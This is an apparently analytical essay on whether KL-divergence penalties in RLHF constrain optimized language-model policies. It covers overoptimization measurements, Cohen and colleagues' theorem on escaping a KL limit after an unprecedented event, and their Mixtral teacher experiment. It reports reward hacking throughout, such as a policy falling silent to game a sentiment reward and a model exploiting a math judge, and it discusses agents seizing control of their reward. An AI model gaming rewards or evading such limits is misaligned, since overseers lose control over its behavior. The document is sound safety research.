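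The true maximum is usually lower, because Z is at least exp(r̄/λ), where r̄ is the imitator's average proxy reward. This lowers the cap to exp((R − r̄)/λ). If r̄ is 0.5, the cap falls from 22,000 to 148.

Halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the cap from 22,000 to 485 million. Doubling the range of the reward has the same effect, so a published λ is of little use without the scale of the reward. For example, *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) uses rewards from −1 to 1, a range of 2, so a λ of 0.1 would give a cap of 485 million there as well.

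The amount of imitation data needed grows in proportion to the cap. Under the earlier assumptions, keeping the probability of an act the staff never perform at or below 0.1% takes about 810 million demonstrated episodes at λ = 0.1 and about 18 trillion at λ = 0.05.

### Why a trained network may miss the optimum

These caps hold for the exact solution, which training only approximates. By the formula above, a policy's shortfall on the penalized objective equals λ·KL(π||π_λ). If λ is 0.1, rewards range from 0 to 1, and a network scores within 0.01 of the best possible value on this objective, its KL divergence from π_λ is at most 0.1 nats. An act that π_λ performs in one episode in a million could still occur in 1.2% of the network's episodes. So a network could nearly maximize the objective and still exceed the cap many times over.

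Training can also make good responses rare. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that raises the probability of sampled responses in proportion to their reward. They construct a case with one prompt in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. Early in training, the average reward rises because other good but suboptimal responses gain probability. Meanwhile, the best response becomes exponentially rare, which they call coverage collapse, so the updates contain almost no signal in its favor and progress stalls.

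The collapse happens even when the algorithm computes its updates exactly, and the KL penalty doesn't prevent it. The penalty weight λ has to be on the order of ε for the policy to come within ε of the highest reward, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back noticeably only after it has collapsed. The theorem shows that collapse can occur, but not how often. In a toy problem with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that a common algorithm with a KL penalty kept both regions at every positive λ they tried.

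Developers also rarely train to convergence. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that stopping early typically leaves the policy close to its starting point, even without an explicit penalty. For a rare harmful act, stopping early might help or hurt, because some policies on the path from β to π_λ may violate the cap.

### The 2022 measurements of overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) carried out the classic measurements of how true utility changes along this path. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every point, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, then optimized language models against the proxies.

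The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of KL(π||β) and fitted constants a and b, the gain in gold score followed

- d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling,
- d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants differ between methods and reward models. The first formula implies that the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at four times the peak's KL. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The second formula implies that the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. It probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

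Larger proxy models and more comparisons raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL doesn't represent the same amount of optimization under both methods.

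In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty let the policy earn more proxy reward at a given KL but didn't measurably improve the gold score at that KL. For the gold score, the penalty acted like stopping training earlier. They therefore set it to zero in all their other runs, but warned that the finding might depend heavily on the training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also implicitly penalizes moving far from a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the starting point.

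*Conditioning Predictive Models* cites these results as a reason to be cautious about the Bayesian reading. It argues that early stopping and PPO's implicit penalty probably don't converge to the posterior that Korbak and colleagues derived, and that such results about the limit only suggest what happens in practice.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned every initial policy on human demonstrations, so they started from real imitators. But they measured only the distance from those imitators and the gold model's score. Neither measurement would have revealed an imitator's error that the gold model failed to penalize.

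### More recent measurements

Later work found the same rise and fall in quality without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula for π_λ so that λ·log(π/β) serves as the reward, and trains the policy directly on human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4 judges quality.

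Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. They prove, for a model with normally distributed true rewards, that the gain over the base policy is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a prompt. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling set by the data by a factor of only about 1.4. A matching construction shows that the ceiling is close to attainable.

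They tested how peak gold reward depends on M, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in this reward, far more than M or the square root of M did. Log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better in two of the settings with noisy labels.

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget on the order of log(pM). That may be right for average reward, but it is dangerous for rare acts. With 300,000 relevant comparisons, the logarithm is 12.6 nats, which is enough for a policy to always perform an act that the imitator performs once in 300,000 episodes. Their experiments couldn't have shown this, because they selected or reweighted 8,192 sampled responses per prompt instead of training policies, and most acts that rare would never have appeared in the samples.

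Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing. They used an online form of DPO in which a judge model compares new pairs of stories from the current policy. Their gold model, trained on votes on Reddit stories, agreed with 79% of the votes on held-out stories. They rated policies on an Elo scale, which turns pairwise wins into a score.

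Judges that reasoned before answering predicted the gold model's preferences more accurately than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained by the reasoning judges reached lower peak gold ratings. In one run, the gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a policy trained by an untuned reasoning judge had by then. A reward model's accuracy on existing human stories was therefore a poor guide to its errors on stories that a policy had optimized for it. (The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.)

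Raychev and colleagues also varied the DPO coefficient that plays the role of λ, using a judge that answered immediately. Cutting the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so the strongest penalty mostly held back improvement in these runs of 260 steps. But in another setting, the policy's peak gold rating was high even though 94% of its outputs at that point opened with the same line, which would be very unlikely in a collection of human stories.

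The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimization, though each round helps less than the one before.

### Keeping, weakening, resetting or dropping the penalty

Recent pipelines differ widely in how they treat the KL term. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents a penalty toward the fine-tuned imitator as typical of RLHF. Raychev and colleagues kept the term when they trained their reasoning judges, but set its coefficient to 0.00003. With a reward from 0 to 1, the cap exp(R/λ) would then have more than 14,000 digits.

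Other developers keep a penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the latest policy. DeepSeek's models and a method called ProRL do this, and the algorithms behind the Kimi models do something equivalent implicitly, according to a 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues. The paper proves that resetting the reference can prevent coverage collapse. Each round can use a strong penalty, which makes it easy to solve, and many small steps can still reach the highest reward.

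For an imitation guarantee, that success is the problem. If each of k rounds reaches its optimum, the result is

π_k ∝ β·exp(k·r̂/λ),

which is what a single round with the penalty λ/k would produce. At the support desk, one round at one star per nat makes the promise in 3.2% of chats, and ten such rounds make it in 99.9%. Every round satisfies its own cap relative to the previous one, while the cap relative to the original imitator grows to exp(kR/λ).

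Some developers drop the KL penalty entirely. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo did so for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as a check of the answer to a math problem. The penalty slows training and may not improve performance. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), which studies whether models disclose their failures, also trains its small research models mostly without the penalty.

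| Treatment of the KL term | Cap relative to the original imitator, at the exact optimum |
|---|---|
| Fixed reference, rewards from 0 to R | exp(R/λ) |
| Fixed reference, tiny λ | exp(R/λ), too large to matter |
| k rounds with reference resets | exp(kR/λ) |
| No KL term | None |

Dropping the KL penalty seems reasonable where a rule can verify success, because the reward's error is then small, although the rule can still miss anything it doesn't check. According to Ackermann and colleagues, removing the penalty risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned model or an AI judge. In one of their runs, a small model learned to exploit a judge on elementary math problems until the model's true reward collapsed, even though the judge had access to the correct answers. They propose steering training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where the proxy is more likely to be wrong. This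 addresses the reward's error but doesn't tie the policy to human behavior.

All the models named here have openly released weights, so they may not represent the practice of companies that keep their models closed.

### Whom the reference model imitates

Everything so far has assumed that β imitates one identifiable group, the support staff. Gao and colleagues started from policies that came fairly close to this, because the last stage of the policies' training used demonstrations that people had written for the purpose. Aouad and colleagues instead started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general assistant that its developer had already tuned. Such a model is not supposed to reproduce the behavior of any particular group of people.

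A model trained on many authors learns a mixture, β = Σ w_i·τ_i, where w_i is author i's share of the data and τ_i is how that author writes. The reward tilts each author's distribution and also changes the shares. Author i's new share is proportional to w_i·E_{τ_i}[exp(r̂/λ)], so it grows if the reward model scores that author's work highly. Suppose one of the desk's 100 employees makes forbidden promises in 10% of her chats and the others make none. Even with a perfect imitator, optimizing at λ = 0.25 raises her share from 1% to about 12%.

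A bad act can become likely under optimization even if very few authors perform it. If one author in 10,000 performs it in a tenth of their texts, a perfect imitator of the mixture performs it in one text out of 100,000. A reward that strongly favors the act could raise that rate to 18% at R = 1 and λ = 0.1. Under a cap of 22,000, the designer therefore has to trust practically every contributor to the data to avoid such acts.

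Training on outputs from other models weakens the claim further. Developers do this deliberately, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues discuss methods in which a model learns from correct answers that it or another model generated. Suppose the company trains its next imitator on a log in which a fifth of the replies come from the optimized policy in the first example, which makes the promise in 1 chat out of 5. A perfect imitator of that log makes the promise in 4.1% of chats. Optimizing it at one star per nat raises this to 12%, compared with 0.33% if staff had written the whole log. The new imitator can have an excellent training loss because the forbidden promise is now an ordinary part of its data.

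Human comparisons don't restore the missing connection to human behavior. Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF is a form of imitation that targets the distribution of responses people chose. But the candidates typically come from the reference model, so people are choosing between two machine-written replies, and a good employee might have sent neither. The people who choose may also differ from those who wrote the demonstrations, and from one another. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with each other on only 68% and 72% of comparisons.

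## A theorem about KL limits on a Bayesian imitator

In the examples so far, the imitator's errors were invented numbers, and a better imitator would have had smaller errors. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every possible explanation of the human data. A policy can still have a modest KL divergence from this imitator while earning nearly the highest possible reward and resembling no human, and collecting more human data hardly changes this.

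### A predictor that considers every program

A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each one a weight. In this case, each hypothesis is a computer program that reads everything that has happened and outputs probabilities for the next action. Whenever a person acts, the predictor multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that action, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Its own prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions:

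β(a|h) = Σ_ν w(ν|h) · ν(a|h),

where h is the history, a is the next action, and w(ν|h) is the weight of program ν after that history.

Cohen and colleagues use a version called Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff, who developed it in the 1960s. Its list contains every program that outputs such predictions, and a program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations start with more weight. The description length of something, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have a small K because a one-line program can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million bits.

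The mixture β imitates the human τ very closely. If a program of K(τ) bits reproduces the human's probabilities, the mixture gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−K(τ) times the probability that the human gives it. KL(τ||β) is therefore at most K(τ) · ln 2 nats over a lifetime of any length. But the same argument applies to every other program on the list, including programs that describe behavior no human would show.

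### The theorem

The theorem treats the agent's lifetime as one long episode. Trusted people take the first actions. The agent then takes over, while the imitator continues to predict what those people would do. The agent maximizes the proxy reward, a utility function U that scores whole histories from 0 to 1.

An event E is any condition on the history. The paper's example is that the next action will probably send an email to the White House. An event is unprecedented when its condition holds for the first time.

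Suppose that E occurs for the first time after the history h, and let v be any number below the highest expected utility that the agent could then achieve. Theorem 1 states that some policy π has an expected utility above v and satisfies

KL(π||β) < ln 2 · [K(U) + K(E) + K(v·β(h)) + d].

The divergence covers the rest of the agent's life and takes the worst case over what the environment does. The term β(h) is the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far. The constant d is the same for every utility function, event, starting time and length of life. β(h) is the only term on the right-hand side that depends on how the humans behave.

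The factor ln 2 converts bits into nats. The 2024 text of the paper divides the sum of description lengths by log 2 when it should multiply, so with natural logarithms, 100 bits would come to 144 nats instead of 69. The published bound is still true, but it is about 2.08 times looser than the one the proof establishes. The error doesn't affect the paper's conclusion that a KL limit relative to a Bayesian imitator doesn't reliably control an advanced agent. Cohen and colleagues state the same conclusion in the abstract of the 2025 version, which appeared at a peer-reviewed conference.

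### The proof

Suppose that the support desk's log ends at chat 999,999, and let E be the arrival of chat number one million.

1. Write a program that searches for a policy with expected utility above v and then follows it. Call this policy π_v.
2. Take any program ν that predicts the staff, and build a second program ν′ with the instruction "do what ν does until E happens, then follow π_v". The list contains every program, so it contains ν′ too. The extra instructions take at most Δ bits, where Δ is the sum in square brackets above. So ν′ starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of ν.
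3. Up to the millionth chat, ν and ν′ have given identical probabilities to everything the staff did. The log has therefore multiplied both weights by the same factors, and their ratio hasn't changed.
4. Do the same for every program on the list. The original weights sum to 1, so the modified programs together hold at least 2^−Δ. From now on they all predict π_v. Hence β(x) ≥ 2^−Δ · π_v(x) for every sequence x of future actions.
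5. The logarithm of π_v/β is therefore never more than Δ · ln 2, and neither is its average, the KL divergence.

The third step requires an event that has never happened before. If the condition had come up before and the staff had gone on answering as usual, the log would be strong evidence against ν′. Because it hasn't come up, even a perfect record of good behavior provides no evidence about what the staff would do after chat one million.

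Sampling from this imitator could still be very safe. If the modified programs have only the guaranteed minimum weight and Δ is 100 bits, the imitator will switch to π_v about once in 10³⁰ lifetimes. The danger comes from an optimizer that searches for the switch under a KL limit large enough to allow it.

### What the switch costs

At 100 extra bits, the switch adds about 69 nats of KL divergence over the agent's entire future. Over 10,000 tokens, that averages 0.007 nats per token, which would look like a very tight limit. The earlier budget of 0.039 nats per token is more than five times as large.

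Most of this KL divergence accumulates early, because the imitator treats the agent's actions as if the trusted people had taken them. After a few actions reveal the switch, the imitator's weights move toward the modified programs, and it begins to predict more of the same behavior. Before the switch, the agent can copy the imitator without adding any KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent with nothing urgent to do could keep copying until a simple new event occurred, and still have its whole KL budget.

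A KL limit below 69 nats doesn't exclude the switch either. A policy can switch with probability p and otherwise act as the imitator does. Because KL divergence is convex, this policy's divergence from the imitator is at most 69p nats, so a limit of 10 nats allows the switch in at least 14% of lifetimes. To keep the probability of a switch to 0.1%, the designer would have to set the limit below about 0.07 nats.

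| Extra bits | Cost of switching for certain | Average over 10,000 tokens | Chance of switching that 10 nats can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 nats | 0.007 nats | 14% |
| 1,000 | 693 nats | 0.07 nats | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 6,931 nats | 0.7 nats | 0.14% |

The proof bounds the likelihood ratio itself, so π_v also satisfies a likelihood-ratio cap of 2^Δ. A quantilizer with a loose enough cap would therefore have the same problem. But if the imitator gives the 100-bit switch only its guaranteed minimum probability, a cap of 22,000 limits the chance of switching to about 2 in 10²⁶.

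### Why more data barely helps

According to Cohen and colleagues, a longer log affects how large a KL budget is safe only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, even though the imitator also gets better at predicting the staff. They suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event in your life during the past month with the simplest one during your second month of life. The recent one is more complicated, but new things still happen. They also mention that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

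By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data.

The proof needs only one kind of event, "the history has reached step T", which is unprecedented whenever it happens. Describing this event takes about as many bits as describing the number T. However large t is, some later number has a very short description, as 10^100 does. A theorem that Zvonkin and Levin published in 1970 gives the rate at which the shortest description of any later number grows with t.

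The proposition alone doesn't guarantee that the simple event will occur within the agent's lifetime. But there is always a power of two between t and 2t, and a program can specify 2^j by containing only j. After about a billion steps, j is 30, which takes about 5 bits plus some overhead. After about a trillion steps, j is 40, which takes less than half a bit more, so a thousand times as much data would raise this part of the bound by only about 0.3 nats. The agent could also use some other new event, such as the first chat in Latin, instead of waiting for the history to double.

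### A total-variation limit

A designer might limit total variation instead, but by the paper's Theorem 2, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the flawed utility.

To see why, suppose that the best policy under the limit gives a suboptimal action more probability than the base does. Moving a small amount ε of that excess to an optimal action increases expected utility. It doesn't increase the total variation, because the removal brings the policy closer to the base by ε and the addition takes it away by at most ε. So the original policy wasn't the best one under the limit.

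The agent can therefore use its whole allowance on the highest-scoring plan, even if the imitator is perfect and no human would ever carry out that plan. By contrast, a KL limit relative to a perfect imitator would rule the plan out. But a Bayesian imitator gives the plan some probability, so KL mostly loses this advantage.

### How much depends on the ideal predictor

No one can run Solomonoff induction, because it requires the outputs of infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Cohen and colleagues concede that relying on it is the main limitation of their negative result. But they argue that Solomonoff induction just formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded. They also cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has argued that neural networks generalize well because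 they approximate a preference for short programs.

The second step of the proof assumes a very strong form of open-mindedness, in which the list contains a switching version of every program on it. If the support desk chose its imitator from a million candidate policies, none of which switched to pursuing ratings, the proof would not apply. A language model has a finite number of possible settings, and no one has shown whether the probability that training leaves on behavior that switches after a new event is far less than 2^−Δ or far more.

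Researchers who work with such idealizations also disagree about how well they describe trained systems. The central model in this field is AIXI, an ideal reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter based on Solomonoff induction. AIXI Labs, a safety organization inspired by Cohen's work, expects agents that learn continually over long periods to converge toward some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, though its founding announcement says this claim needs to be made more rigorous. A commenter objected that advanced AI doesn't solve the problem that AIXI solves, because developers choose rewards as signals to elicit the behavior they want. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, an essay defending the approach, concedes that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, if at all. It therefore looks for guarantees that hold whatever the constant factors are, and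 Theorem 1 contains several constants.

### How long the extra program is

Cohen and colleagues don't give a value for d, but they call it small because it covers only the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. At eight bits per character, 100 bits is about 12 characters of text, which seems optimistic for such a program. A 10,000-bit program would be about 1,250 characters long. Its switch would require 6,931 nats, which would take about 180,000 tokens to accumulate at 0.039 nats per token. The figures also depend on the programming language, since one with a built-in command for planning would make d much smaller.

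The description length of the utility function could be a bigger obstacle. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that receives rewards as part of its observations, so U only has to add them up. A language model in RLHF typically doesn't see its score in the text. If the added program had to contain a reward model with 6 billion parameters at 16 bits each, K(U) could approach 96 billion bits, and the bound would be useless. But the proof works for any policy with a short description, whether or not the program derives it from U. If a simple trick earns a high reward, the added program only has to describe the trick. In the experiment that accompanies the theorem, a language model playing a teacher learned a policy of this kind. Cohen and colleagues say the experiment therefore doesn't confirm the step from near-maximal reward to simplicity.

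The third term, K(v·β(h)), is the hardest to interpret. The search program needs a target that determines when it stops. For technical reasons, it can only compare that target with a policy's expected utility multiplied by the probability of the history, so the target is v·β(h). We can choose v so that this product is a simple number, though this leaves v somewhat further from the maximum.

Suppose the history consists of a million steps, and the mixture assigned probability one half to each. Then β(h) is 2^−1,000,000. Writing down the exponent takes about 20 bits, and specifying a target within 1% of the maximum takes about 7 more. This term can therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, which is slow but faster than the growth in Proposition 2. The proof can probably avoid this term by giving the search a number of computing steps instead of a target. The search gets closer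 to the best policy the longer it runs, so an enormous number with a short description would be enough.

### Whether an agent would find the policy

Theorem 1 proves that a policy exists within the limit. An optimizer that finds the best policy within that limit must do at least as well as that policy, though it may find a different one. Existing training methods, which reinforce samples from the current policy, don't search that thoroughly. If the imitator makes a certain switch once in 10³⁰ lifetimes, training that starts from the imitator will practically never sample it.

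*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum discussion, makes a similar case for optimism. The opening post considers a machine that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and does so by blowing the building up. It argues that a model trained by small changes to its action probabilities will generally avoid such a plan unless similar strategies have worked for it before. One commenter doubts that KL divergence does much to restrain long-term plans, because a model could write long, natural-sounding paragraphs and conclude from them that it should exploit the reward. Neither writer tests this, but the reply describes how a policy can keep its total KL divergence low if most of its tokens are ordinary and only the few that set its course diverge sharply from the base model.

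Rarity protects less against a planner, because a planner can work out the result of an action without trying it. It also protects less against training that reaches the switch through intermediate steps that each earn some reward. Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with superhuman planning agents.

In the theorem, the mixture predicts the environment's responses as well as the humans' actions, and "near-maximal" means near-maximal according to those predictions. After an unprecedented event, the predictions may be wrong, and the policy could actually earn very little. The paper's scenario therefore also assumes that the agent is clever enough to recognize the strategies that would work. A mistaken agent could still do damage by trying and failing to take control of its reward.

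### Whether near-maximal reward has to be harmful

A policy that scores close to the maximum is a problem only if a high score requires something bad. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work to support the premise that it does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, when resources are limited, maximizing a utility function that omits some of what people value can lead to arbitrarily bad results. Turner and coauthors found that optimal policies tend to seek power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that an agent can make its long-term reward nearly certain only by controlling everything that might interfere, including people.

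They have in mind an agent acting in the real world that could seize control of its own reward and set it to the maximum forever. They consider it fairly plausible that only unsafe strategies of this sort would achieve near-maximal reward permanently. If so, a safety limit must at least keep the agent's reward well below the maximum, and Theorem 1 shows that a KL limit may fail to do even that.

The premise is much weaker for a support assistant whose task ends with each chat. The highest rating may come from making a forbidden promise, which is bad but doesn't require control over anyone. In chess, a player can earn the maximum reward by winning. The commenter on AIXI Labs' announcement similarly argues that developers now mostly combine pretraining with reinforcement learning in separate episodes, where rewards are relatively easy to judge and the reward channel is relatively secure. The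 commenter accepts that this may not last, but expects that any replacement will have to solve the same problem of conveying what people want.

*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* predicts that laboratories will run systems on longer tasks while the systems continue to learn from rewards, which would bring them closer to the case in the theorem. It also discusses Alex Turner's objection that rewards shape a system's behavior without becoming its goal. If he is right, training may never produce a policy that pursues reward regardless of the consequences. But the theorem would still apply to any policy that did, because a KL limit depends on the actions a policy takes and not on why it takes them.

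One reader of Cohen and colleagues argued in a forum discussion that if a system can extrapolate from past rewards to rewards in a new situation, it can probably also extrapolate from past behavior to normal behavior there. A second reader replied that rewards extend further, because people might happily reward a cure for malaria even if the work included steps they would never have taken themselves. The theorem is compatible with the first reader's view. The ideal imitator may extrapolate normal behavior very well and give it nearly all the probability, but the agent needs only the small probability left for other behavior, and the KL budget determines how much the agent can increase it.

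Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers who want to constrain an agent with a KL limit should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation. They suggest using an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. A later proposal keeps the Bayesian reasoning but applies it to the agent's expectations about reward. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) study an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but that considers it possible to receive a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of high rewards, the agent becomes averse to novel schemes. The kind of uncertainty about new situations that allows reward-seeking with little KL divergence in Theorem 1 therefore gives this agent a reason to avoid them.

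## An experiment with a language model playing a teacher

Theorem 1 concerns a predictor that no one can run. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested whether an ordinary language model has a similar weakness, using the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an openly released model that they called nearly state of the art.

### The conversation and the reward

In each episode, a teacher and a student continue a short opening transcript until it reaches 256 tokens. Mixtral writes the student's lines at a temperature of 0.05, so they are almost deterministic. The optimized policy π writes the teacher's lines. The imitator β is Mixtral writing the teacher's lines at a temperature of 1.

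After each student reply, a small model called DistilBERT rates how positive the reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and π receives the rating as its reward. This is a plausible reward as long as the teacher talks the way teachers normally do, since a good teacher probably gets more cheerful replies than a bad one. But π maximizes the sum of the ratings, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. The sum therefore favors many short exchanges. If an ordinary exchange took 40 tokens and earned 0.9, then 240 tokens would hold six exchanges and earn 5.4. Empty exchanges of 8 tokens each would earn 15. (These token counts are invented.)

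### A budget built into the network

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual penalty on each token but couldn't find a workable λ. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning at all. Some developers adjust λ during training instead. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first project to apply RLHF to language models chose a target KL and changed λ by up to 2% per update to reach it. This keeps KL near the target but doesn't set a hard limit.

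Cohen and colleagues instead built a limit into the policy. They trained a single layer that reads Mixtral's internal activations and the fraction of the episode remaining. For each token, the policy works as follows.

1. The layer adjusts Mixtral's scores for all 32,000 possible tokens, which gives a new distribution.
2. An extra output sets the fraction of the remaining KL budget to use on this token.
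3. A search finds the mixture of the new distribution and Mixtral's own whose KL divergence from Mixtral equals that amount. If no mixture reaches it, the policy uses the new distribution alone.
4. The policy draws a token from the mixture and subtracts log(π/β) for that token from the budget.

At the start of training, the extra output sets a target of using one sixteenth of the remaining budget on each token. At that rate, about 64% of the budget would be gone after 16 tokens. Training can change the fraction, but the design already favors using the budget early, so the policies didn't have to learn all of that behavior.

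The last step also lets the expected divergence exceed the budget. Suppose 1 nat remains and Mixtral gives some token a probability of 1%. The policy can raise this to 33%, because the KL divergence of that step is only 0.89 nats. If the token comes up, the policy subtracts ln 33, or 3.5 nats, and the budget goes negative. If another token comes up, the log ratio is negative, so the budget grows and the policy can try again. With one such retry, the expected divergence is 1.5 nats. The true divergences in the experiment may therefore have been somewhat above the nominal budgets.

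The method in *Anchored Decoding* (2026), designed to reduce the risk that a language model reproduces copyrighted text, avoids this problem. It also carries unused budget forward, but subtracts each step's KL divergence from the budget, whichever token is sampled. The remaining budget therefore can't become negative, and the paper proves that the divergence of the whole sequence stays within the limit.

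Cohen and colleagues trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. Each run lasted 6 million steps, and the budget rose from zero to its full size over the first half. They discarded one of the 10-nat policies because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable for studying what a well-optimized policy does, but one run in four at that budget failed to find the strategy.

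### Silence

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher stops talking. The policy uses much of the budget to leave its first few turns blank. The student's replies then become blank too, and each one earns a reward of 0.5. Once the transcript contains several blank turns, Mixtral predicts more of them, so the policy can continue the pattern with little further divergence. The policy also switches from double to single spacing, which fits more exchanges into 256 tokens and again adds divergence mainly when it switches.

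A budget of 10 nats is too small for the policy to make the change in spacing or to reliably keep the student's replies empty. The policy still uses almost all of the budget to move toward silence, and it partly succeeds.

The student probably contributes to this result, because Mixtral also writes the student's lines and tends to continue the pattern in the transcript. A human student might ask whether the teacher was still there, and π would then have to use more KL to stay silent.

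Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat policies | Base model, 88.7% (±3.6) | Base model, 96.0% (±2.2) |
| Base model against 10-nat policies | Base model, 84.7% (±4.1) | Base model, 71.0% (±5.1) |
| 10-nat against 20-nat policies | 10-nat, 82.3% (±4.3) | 10-nat, 85.7% (±4.0) |

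The widths of these intervals imply about 300 pairs per comparison. That is enough to show that these particular policies were worse, at least as rated by a judge model that is now several generations old. But the intervals don't account for differences between training runs, and each budget had only three usable policies.

### Longer conversations

Cohen and colleagues then trained the policies for another 3 million steps on episodes of 512 tokens, with the same total KL budgets. This halved the average KL per token, but the proportion of empty teacher replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because a longer conversation contains more turns after the switch to silence.

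A KL budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and one of 20 nats over 512 tokens both average 0.039 nats per token, but the second produces more silence. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about total KL instead of KL per token.

### How rare silence is in human data

The results so far concern the distance between π and Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues also consider the distance between π and people. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 (about e^10) conversations collected for training would have a teacher repeatedly saying nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They therefore guess that KL(π||τ) is above 10 nats, although KL(π||β) is at most 10.

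This calculation applies to a policy that is silent in every episode. For other policies, grouping all conversations into "silent" and "not silent" gives a lower bound on KL(π||τ) that depends on how often π is silent.

| Share of π's episodes that are silent | Human rate below which silence alone implies more than 10 nats | Human rate below which silence alone implies more than 20 nats |
|---|---|---|
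| 100% | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 485 million |
| 90% | 1 in 96,000 | 1 in 6.4 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 1.9 billion | 1 in 940 quadrillion |

The 10-nat policies were only partly silent, so the human rate might have to be far below 1 in 22,000. The 20-nat policies were silent more reliably, but they are further from people than their budget only if the human rate is below about 1 in 485 million, which is much harder to judge by intuition. A looser definition of silence, such as three blank turns in one conversation, would cover more of π's episodes but also more human ones. (Other differences between π and people would add to the divergence, so the guess could be right even where silence alone doesn't establish it.)

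The human rate is an assumption. The relevant distribution is the text Mixtral learned from, which differs from what teachers do in classrooms. That text may include worksheets with blank lines after "Teacher:" and "Student:", or transcripts that lost their content during extraction. If such pages are common enough, Mixtral's probability for silence could be accurate. The policy would then be fairly close to Mixtral's training data, even though it wouldn't behave like a real teacher.

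Even if the guess is correct, the experiment doesn't separate errors in the imitator from errors in the reward. Suppose people fell silent in one conversation out of 22,000 and Mixtral reproduced that rate exactly. A 10-nat budget would still allow π to be silent every time, and the sum of ratings would still favor silence. Measuring the imitator's contribution would require counting silent conversations in both the base model's samples and its training data.

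### Steps of the theory the experiment left untested

The experiment doesn't confirm that policies with near-maximal reward are simple. Silence is simple and probably optimal here, but it is optimal because of how this reward treats empty replies. Cohen and colleagues say the experiment does illustrate the rest of the argument, in which an imitator assigns some probability to simple behavior that people would never show and an optimizer exploits it.

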